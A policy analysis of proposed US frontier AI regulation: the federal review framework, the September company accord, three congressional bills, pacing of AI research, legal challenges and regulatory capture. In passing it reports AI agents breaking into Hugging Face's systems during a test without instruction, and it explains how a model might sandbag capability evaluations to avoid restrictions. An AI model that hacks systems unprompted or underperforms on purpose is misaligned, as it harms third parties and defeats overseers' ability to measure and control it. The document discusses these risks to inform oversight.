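The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models made in the United States, and Nolan points out that Chinese ones seem to escape review as well. The exemption spares smaller American developers some delay, which may help them compete with China. But it is backwards for safety, because the government can suspend a closed model after release, as it did with Fable 5, whereas it can stop an open-weight model only before anyone has downloaded it. Some open-weight developers don't want the exemption, because they fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

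Critics on the left and right say the framework amounts to licensing. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that companies can't freely refuse a request after seeing what happened to Anthropic. It also warns that a president could use secret rules to favour friendly companies or to demand that models express certain views. A White House official has rejected the label and said that the government doesn't give approvals under the framework.

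The official has a point about the law, because a developer can still legally release a model without showing it to anyone, whereas a company can't legally sell an unapproved drug. But according to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress in July that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers that don't follow the path set out in the June order. So developers will probably treat the review as compulsory, even if a court might later decide that the tools don't give BIS that power.

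The critics are therefore mostly right about the effect on large developers, but the framework may be less predictable than licensing. A drug company knows in advance which trials the FDA wants, while a developer outside the August meeting may not know whether its next model is covered. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants federal AI rules, said of the framework, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," but many tech companies don't know either.

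### The September accord and its deadlines

The administration published its next set of rules without making them law. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) The companies promised to adopt internal controls, set up safety monitoring teams, hire outside auditors and have an independent board committee check on all this. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation, although *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the White House was considering whether to make the promises legally binding.

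Trump then announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, who runs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is one of its vice chairs. The task force had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

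Putting an intelligence chief in charge makes sense if the main danger is foreign hackers, because much of the evidence will be secret. It makes less sense for harms to ordinary users, and it gives the public little chance to see how the government decides. Representative Lori Trahan had already objected to the August framework on these grounds, saying that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

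The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists. (xAI is part of SpaceX, which appears in its place.)

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
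| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put basic standards for those controls into effect inside the company |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee meet and check whether the company is keeping its promises |

The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the controls should stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, and that the plans should cover cybersecurity and biosecurity. These are sensible priorities after the escapes of 2026.

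The dates are much easier to check than the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023. Anyone should be able to find out in January whether Meta has hired an auditor, if Meta names it. The auditor's work is much less clear. The companies choose their own auditors and presumably pay them, an arrangement that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat. The audits also have no deadline, so a company could hire a firm on 30 December and give it very little to do until summer.

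The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. The task force could criticise the company publicly, and the FTC could investigate whether a broken public promise had deceived customers, which may be one reason Ferguson is on the task force. Officials might also be less friendly when the company next wants to release a model. Commerce could in theory send another export letter, but it would have trouble explaining how failing to hire an auditor creates a risk that Chinese or Russian military intelligence will get the model.

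## What would the bills before Congress change?

Three proposals in Congress would give officials powers designed for AI, so they would no longer have to rely on export law and voluntary promises. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has revised her FRONTIER Act. On 2 December 2026, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a draft of the SAFE AI Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

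*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) points out that all three bills share a basic design. A regulator in the Commerce Department would organise tests of advanced models, and the government could block a dangerous one. The bills differ in who does the testing, what has to be proven about a model, and whether officials can also slow down its developer.

### From one national standard to a federal minimum

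The leading proposal six months earlier was much gentler. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released the draft Great American AI Act in June. It ran to more than 250 pages, according to the Cato Institute, and also covered education, cybersecurity and international cooperation. Large frontier developers would have had to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, or pay penalties. Private verifiers would have reported to CAISI at least twice a year. If a verifier thought a model was too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to step in, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner.

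In return, developers would have got three years of preemption, during which federal law would override state laws on the same subject (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could override three state laws on frontier developers.

Obernolte and Trahan defended the trade in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that people's protection shouldn't depend on their zip code and that developers shouldn't have to follow dozens of different regimes. The zip code argument is weak for frontier models, because people in Ohio can read the safety framework that a company publishes under California law, and they also benefit if that law makes the company's models safer. The argument about different regimes is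 also weak while New York's law closely follows California's. It would be much stronger if several states began to license models, because a developer would then need permission from each of them.

The June draft was tougher than the state laws in one respect. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a "critical safety incident" didn't have to involve actual harm, so the draft might have covered a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which California's law missed. But the draft left out the states' category for models that deceive their developers, and it exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption made it worse than nothing.

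The first FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July with four co-sponsors from both parties, let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, it would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally left states free to regulate how people use AI. Trahan's revised version doesn't override stronger state laws, and neither do the other two bills. Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

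### The three bills compared

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) |
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | CAISI, with new powers, in the Commerce Department |
| Covered models | Frontier models | The most advanced models | Frontier models, including those used only inside the company |
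| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the company |
| Safety standards | No binding federal standards | The regulator must approve the model | The government sets standards that models must meet |
| Power to block | The government can block a dangerous model | No release without approval | The commerce secretary can block a release and issue emergency halt orders |
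| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

SAFE would also make a developer liable when its model does something unintended that harms a third party. This rule fits the Hugging Face hack well, since nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack another company. It fits fraud less well, because a model that writes a convincing letter for a fraudster is doing what its user intended. Like any liability rule, it would deter only developers that can pay damages.

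In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), safety and consumer groups asked the Senate for binding safety standards set by government, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further. SAFE seems to meet all three requests. FRONTIER meets the last two but lacks the binding government standards, which the groups called the minimum.

Rep. Sara Jacobs describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, the Republican sponsor, likes that it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. The drawback is that the strictest state could in effect set the rules for the whole country, since a developer is unlikely to build a separate model for one state.

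### One model, three procedures

Suppose all three bills are in force and a developer has just finished training a model that writes excellent software. In early tests, the model sometimes broke into well-defended networks, and nobody is sure whether the safeguards will prevent this. The company wants to give its own researchers access on Monday and release the model to the public in six weeks.

Under FRONTIER, an independent verification organisation examines the model. There is no federal standard for the model to meet, so the verifier can only describe the danger, and officials decide whether to act. If they cannot decide, the release goes ahead.

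Under MONITOR, the same verifier might write the same report, but the company couldn't release the model until the regulator approved it, so indecision by officials would delay public access. A licence for release wouldn't by itself stop the company's researchers from using the model before approval. That gap matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test.

Under SAFE, government evaluators already work at the company and test the model before the company's researchers start using it. The model must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block it if it seems unacceptably dangerous. If the model is later released and breaks into a hospital's network without being instructed to, the hospital can seek damages from the developer.

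The bills therefore differ most when the evidence is unclear, which Anthropic says is already normal for biological weapons. With the figures from the earlier example, MONITOR's default is better if the unresolved chance of harm is 2%, and FRONTIER's is better if it is 0.2%. A good test would matter more than the choice of default, because it would leave fewer unclear cases.

Whoever runs the tests will need a lot of skilled staff. Commenting on a similar proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to test before release is only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch, which favours SAFE. In September, Schiff had praised the idea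 of independent monitors inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). MONITOR's private verifiers might find it easier to recruit staff, since they could pay more than the government does. But they would need protection from the companies they inspect, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did.

### Limiting how fast AI improves

Most safety rules focus on whether a particular model is dangerous, but SAFE would also let officials regulate how quickly a developer moves from one model to the next. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could make a company set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on the inputs to frontier model development, presumably including computing power. It could also require "meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

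The worry behind this is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better one, which helps build the next. Suppose a developer takes 12 months to build a model that doubles the speed of its research, and each later model doubles it again. The second model would take six months, the third three, and so on, so the whole series would fit within 24 months however many models it included. Real research wouldn't speed up so smoothly, because experiments need chips and time however clever the researcher is. But even a smaller speedup would leave outsiders less time to examine each model just as the models became more powerful.

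People who work on these systems share the concern. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They know the technology well, and many would probably lose money if it slowed down, which makes the letter more credible than a similar one from a company's competitors. But they asked for tools to make pacing possible, whereas SAFE would create the legal power before anyone has shown that the tools work. They also asked for an international effort, which no act of Congress can provide on its own.

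Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a simpler rule in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When a developer has a model much stronger than its last one, it would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. Amodei also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training, though not a general pause. (David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".)

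One advantage of a fixed wait is that it matters more as research speeds up. A wait of 75 days adds about a fifth to a step that would otherwise take a year, but more than doubles a step that would take two months. In the example of shrinking steps, ten waits would total 750 days, so the series could no longer finish within two years. The slowdown would be smaller if the company kept working with its older model during the wait. A company might also avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counts as "much stronger".

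Amodei asks for much more in his outline than Anthropic did in a draft bill it had been circulating to lawmakers. Politico published the leaked draft in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might even make dangerous models legally harder to block than they are today. Lawmakers should probably judge Anthropic by the draft bill rather than by Amodei's outline.

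Senator Bernie Sanders's bill goes furthest. It would ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). A pause is easier to understand than a limit on growth, but it would also stop work that is harmless or useful for safety. SAFE's power is more flexible, which gives officials a much harder job.

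### The 18-month delay

The commerce secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost as soon as SAFE became law, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. If the president signed it in March 2027, developers wouldn't have to meet most of its requirements until September 2028.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, AI systems could handle tasks six times as long by the end of the delay. METR's later work at Anthropic suggests that progress there has roughly doubled in speed, which would make the increase even larger.

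There are good reasons for some delay. CAISI would have to hire evaluators, write standards and take comments on them, and a hurried standard might be useless or easy to challenge in court. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because the technical standards weren't ready. But some of SAFE's measures don't depend on a finished standard. Within a few months, developers could start reporting incidents and giving evaluators access, and what the evaluators learned would help CAISI write better standards. If officials relied on emergency orders in the meantime, they would have a drastic power and little of the information they need to use it well, much as they did in June.

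### How would anyone measure the pace?

To enforce a limit on how fast capabilities grow, officials need a way to measure them, such as the length of tasks a model can complete. If a company's best model can handle eight-hour tasks and the rule allows one doubling every eight months, the company would be allowed to reach about 23 hours a year later. To check this, testers need tasks of that length and reliable data on how long people take to do them. Timing one person on each of 100 such tasks would take 2,300 hours of skilled work, and the tasks would soon be too easy for new models.

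A company could also make its model look less capable than it is. It might give the testers a version without its best tools, or train the model to do badly on the kinds of task being tested. The model might also underperform without the company's involvement, if it could infer that a good score would lead to restrictions. Evaluators inside the company are better placed to detect this, because they can compare the official score with what the staff use the model for.

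Inputs such as chips and electricity are easier to count. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and it can account for 60 million of them using its records. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the missing 12 million hours are enough for about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly as many as it took to train GPT-4. An inspector with the company's chip records and electricity bills could notice a large secret training run, although a small one might look like idle time.

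But a limit on computing power doesn't stop models from becoming more capable. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued, a company that used the same amount of computing power for two years could end up training a model that would have required eight times as much at the start. Automated research could speed this up, at the time when officials would most want the limit to work.

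Automated research is also hard to detect from outside a company, because a thousand AI agents designing experiments use chips in much the same way as a thousand agents answering customers' questions. Officials would have to read logs of what the agents were doing, and employees who reported that the logs were wrong would need legal protection.

Another approach is to test directly how well AI systems can do AI research. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, sponsored for this purpose. The bill would only monitor the trend, but it could supply the measurements that a limit would need. However, a study as long as METR's at Anthropic would use up most or all of Amodei's waiting period.

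Human oversight would need a definition too. Suppose a company's agents propose 2,000 experiments a day and ten employees have to approve them. In an eight-hour day, each employee would have less than two and a half minutes per experiment and would probably approve nearly everything. A rule that only required a person's approval would be easy to satisfy, so CAISI might have to limit the number of experiments per reviewer, or test whether reviewers catch bad proposals planted among the real ones.

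### Free speech and delegated power

Developers could challenge any of these bills in court, arguing, for example, that a law controlling what a model may output, or whether a company may publish the model, violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Cato Institute raised the question of free expression even about the milder June draft.

Disclosure rules are the easiest to defend. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require advertisers to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information. A test score or an incident report probably qualifies, but a company's opinion about contested risks might not. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

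A power to block release is riskier, because courts are very suspicious of any rule that requires official permission to speak. Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel ruled that export licences for encryption source code were an unconstitutional restraint on speech, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never replaced it. In 2025 the judge in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI declined, at an early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

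Congress can reduce the risk by having the regulator examine what a model can do, such as break into computers, rather than the opinions it expresses. It could also adopt the safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required film censors to act quickly, carry the burden of proof and get a prompt decision from a court. If judges treated models like films, MONITOR would be the most open to challenge of the three bills, because it makes the company wait for permission. The June draft would have sent a dispute over release to a court, which was slower but safer on this point.

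Developers could also argue that Congress was giving its lawmaking power to an agency. Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court hasn't struck down a law for giving an agency too much discretion since 1935, and it rejected another such challenge in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Developers would still have reason to challenge SAFE's power over pace, because deciding how fast is too fast is close to a pure policy choice. Congress could make part of that choice itself by tying the limit to something specific, such as whether people can still review what the agents are doing.

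A clear statute would nevertheless put officials in a much better position than they were in when they wrote to Anthropic. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court said that agencies need clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. Stretching export law to cover questions typed into a chatbot could be challenged for lacking that authority, which a law plainly allowing the commerce secretary to block a frontier model would provide.

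FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on private verifiers. In *Consumers' Research*, the court allowed a private company to help run a federal programme because the agency kept control of the decisions. Under either bill, verifiers should therefore be able to test and recommend, while a public official makes the final decision.

### The votes and the signature

A bill needs a majority in the House, which is 218 votes if every member votes, and a majority in the Senate. Opponents in the Senate can usually keep debate going unless 60 of its 100 members vote to end it. The president then has to sign the bill. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes.

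None of the three bills is close to passing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bills it hasn't passed by then will expire. Schiff will therefore almost certainly have to reintroduce MONITOR a month after first introducing it. SAFE's sponsors were still asking for comments on their plans in late November.

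Democrats will control both chambers from January, which should help all three bills. But the bills will almost certainly need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Maloy is the only Republican sponsoring any of them. Some Republican interest extends beyond the sponsors. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a "kill switch" for AI models that go rogue, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.

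Preemption could return in exchange for those votes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The federal power to block dangerous models might be worth more than several state disclosure laws, but only if the agency has the staff and the will to use it.

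Getting President Trump's signature may be the hardest part. The June executive order ruled out compulsory licensing, which MONITOR would create, and in September Trump said the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes", which SAFE would allow. But Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the administration already does through its voluntary reviews. A president who wants to keep deciding which models are released might accept a law that confirms that power, but would have less reason to accept one that requires published standards and lets companies appeal to a judge.

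## Would regulation be captured or drive AI abroad?

Two objections apply to almost every policy a government could adopt on AI. One is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The other is displacement, in which strict rules in one country push developers or their customers to another.

### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is the classic account of capture. He argued that industries usually seek and get the regulation that governs them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. The state can give companies things they can't easily get for themselves, such as subsidies, fixed prices and barriers to new competitors, and politicians want votes and money in return.

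Companies tend to benefit from this bargain because they are few and the public is large. Suppose a rule makes 100 million people each pay $2 more a year for AI subscriptions, and the extra money is split evenly among five developers. Each developer gains $40 million a year, enough to fund a lot of lobbying. A customer who spent an afternoon fighting the rule would lose more than $2 worth of time.

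One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new long-distance airline start since the board was created in 1938. Requiring a licence for frontier models could protect existing developers in the same way if nobody else could afford to meet the conditions.

The theory has trouble explaining why Congress voted in 1978 to end the board's control over routes and fares, although most of the large airlines objected. Sam Peltzman had already softened the theory in 1976. He argued that a politician who gives an industry everything it wants will lose too many voters, so companies usually get only part of it.

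Capture is also easy to allege, because almost any rule helps somebody. The Harvard scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss therefore proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Under their test, anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it, towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry deliberately caused much of the move.

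Carpenter and Moss call capture strong if the public would be better off without the regulation, and weak if the regulation still does more good than harm. Strong capture is a reason to abolish an agency, but an agency under weak capture is worth repairing. They also point out that companies often use their influence to loosen rules, whereas Stigler worried more about rules that keep competitors out.

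### How AI companies influence policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen of them described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten influence over academic research, and nine control of information. The experts worried mostly about weak or missing regulation, or rules that favour some goals over others. Interviews like these show how companies might influence policy, but they don't measure how often that influence changes a law.

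In 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI, while publicly calling for regulation, had privately urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The final Act gave such models separate rules. Policy moved in OpenAI's direction, but other companies and some governments wanted the same thing, so OpenAI's lobbying may not have been decisive. It is also debatable whether the change hurt the public, since a general-purpose model has too many uses to assess as one high-risk product.

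AI companies have been spending more on politics. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta spent about $26 million. Election campaigns attracted much larger sums. In January 2026, Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI rules, said it had raised $125 million. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

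The companies are therefore funding opposite policies, which makes it harder for the industry to capture policymakers. But much of the pro-safety side's money comes from Anthropic, which is also a frontier developer, so that side may neglect rules Anthropic dislikes.

Political spending doesn't show that developers got the rules they wanted. The leading House proposals became stricter between June and December, and the later ones dropped the preemption of stronger state laws that developers had wanted. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI leaders were becoming "a monumental political liability". An industry in that position can still win favours in the details of a bill, which few voters follow.

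### Is Amodei's plan regulatory capture?

In 2025 David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Vice President JD Vance made a similar suggestion that February, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Sacks repeated the charge on 30 November 2026, when Dario Amodei published his plan for federal AI legislation.

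Sacks says "big labs can absorb" the fixed costs (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*), but he thinks the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a company that earns $10 billion would spend 0.2% of its revenue on them, and one that earns $40 million would spend half. Simple, cheap approval procedures might not fix this. Carpenter (2024) argues in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the main cost of approval regulation is the required experiments, not the agency's decision.

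The charge would be persuasive if the rules covered small companies. Sacks says they would, because the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations is about a hundredth of what leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He is right that this is no longer much computing power. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run at the threshold costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

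But Anthropic's June framework has a second test, which limits it to developers that have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The start-up with $40 million in revenue would therefore pay nothing unless it met the research threshold. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $20 million would be 4% of revenue. An earlier Anthropic proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, also called for exempting smaller developers. Most of Sacks's argument fails if a bill based on Amodei's plan keeps the second test, but it becomes much stronger if the bill drops it.

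The exemption wouldn't help a company that wanted to challenge Anthropic directly, because it would have to cross the threshold to do so. But it would probably be spending billions on computing power, so the testing costs would be a fairly minor obstacle. A limit on speed might be more useful to the leaders. If every developer has to wait 75 days before using a much stronger model in its research, a follower can't overtake by skipping the wait. But the rule also slows the leader and gives followers still below the threshold time to catch up.

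Several parts of the plan would burden Anthropic. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking a monopoly would usually ask for the opposite. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by six weeks and committed to a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. These sacrifices are modest. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

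The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October is better evidence of self-interest. Hashim reports that outside evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the developer could also pay its evaluator, provided this didn't affect the evaluator's independence. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge, who would give its view no special weight. The judge would have to consider how a block might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the bill didn't mention the harm of leaving a dangerous model on sale.

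These provisions would make regulation too weak, whereas Sacks complains that Anthropic wants too much of it. Anthropic's motive was understandable, because the government had shut down its best models in June without publishing its reasons. But a rule that protects a developer from arbitrary government action can also block reasonable action. After critics objected, Anthropic said its language on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

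Under Carpenter and Moss's test, neither document is capture yet, because Congress hasn't passed either. The November plan is also unlikely to be an attempt at capture, since much of it would restrict Anthropic more than its smaller rivals. The October draft is more likely to be one. Sacks has his own interests too. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* reports that he made much of his fortune investing in technology companies, so he may be sympathetic to start-ups that regulation would burden.

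Their disagreement may be narrower than it sounds. In October, Sacks wrote that some of the ideas in Anthropic's draft "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A high threshold would partly meet his objection, but it would leave out small models. VandeHei and Allen note that these worry safety advocates too, especially the ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

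### When politicians control the licence

Politicians can also misuse a regulator. In September 1972, President Nixon said privately that the Washington Post, which was investigating Watergate, would have "damnable, damnable problems" renewing its television licences. Within months, groups that included Nixon's associates challenged the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The Post kept both licences, but it spent more than $1 million on lawyers and its share price fell sharply.

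An AI licence would give officials similar leverage. Suppose a delay costs a developer $10 million a day. An official who can start a 30-day review can threaten the company with a loss of $300 million, and might hint that the review would go faster if its model gave friendlier answers about the president. The developer could comply without anyone issuing an order, so a court would have no order to examine.

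Governments already try to influence the political content of language models' output. China tests chatbots for political content before the public can use them. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality". A developer that doesn't want government customers can ignore a purchasing rule, but it would have to comply if the same standard were a condition of a licence.

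Officials shut down Anthropic's models in June without a licensing law, so refusing to pass one wouldn't remove this danger. Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, a newsletter essay by opponents of FDA-style licensing, argues that the unexplained shutdown was worse than a licensing system and asks Congress for a law with clear standards, open procedures and civilian administration. A narrow licensing law might therefore give officials less room for abuse than the current mixture of export controls and private requests.

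### Do strict rules drive developers away?

Whether a developer can escape a law by moving abroad depends on what the law covers. If it covers every model sold in a country, a developer that moves its laboratory abroad must still comply or give up its customers there. If it covers only models trained in the country, the developer can avoid it by training elsewhere.

The United States and the EU can regulate sales more strictly than a small country can, because developers would lose more by leaving. If compliance costs $30 million a year, a developer will comply to stay in a market where it makes $500 million, but will leave one where it makes $10 million. A US limit on the pace of AI research would be easier to escape by moving abroad, although the developer would need new data centres and a supply of advanced chips, whose export the US government restricts.

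Companies often threaten to leave. In August 2024, OpenAI warned that California's SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, replied that it would apply to any company that did business in California, wherever it was based. The governor vetoed the bill, so OpenAI's prediction was never tested. OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed in San Francisco under SB 53, but that law demands much less than SB 1047 would have.

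The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, offers better evidence. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store. It found that the law caused about a third of them to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half.

The law also helped some large companies, at least for a while. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising. In the week after the law took effect, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in that market rose by 17%. Both changes had faded overall by the end of the year, but the effect on advertising lasted.

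These studies support Sacks's point about fixed costs, but they provide little evidence that work moved abroad. An American app maker had to follow the same rules if it served Europeans, so much of the lost work may not have been done anywhere. The GDPR also applies to companies of all sizes, with only minor exemptions for small ones. A law that covered five to ten frontier developers would not have the same effect on small firms.

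Users can sometimes get around a rule without leaving the country. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) tracked more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half for the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing such blocks also rose in Italy.

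### Chinese models and foreign customers

American opponents of regulation worry most about China. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that China was about six months behind at the frontier, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. On those figures, that delay would use up about a third of the American lead.

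A slowdown of several years would use up America's entire lead over China. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take a slowdown that long, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. So the risk of China getting ahead is a serious objection to a long American pause, but a much weaker one to testing or a short wait.

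Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release capable open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and an American rule about closed models doesn't bind the people who download them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese models made up about 17% of a year's downloads from Hugging Face, slightly more than American models did. If open models take at least six months to match a dangerous capability, restricting the American model that has it first still gives defenders at least six months to prepare. Six months is long enough to fix many software flaws, but probably too short to build much protection against a biological weapon.

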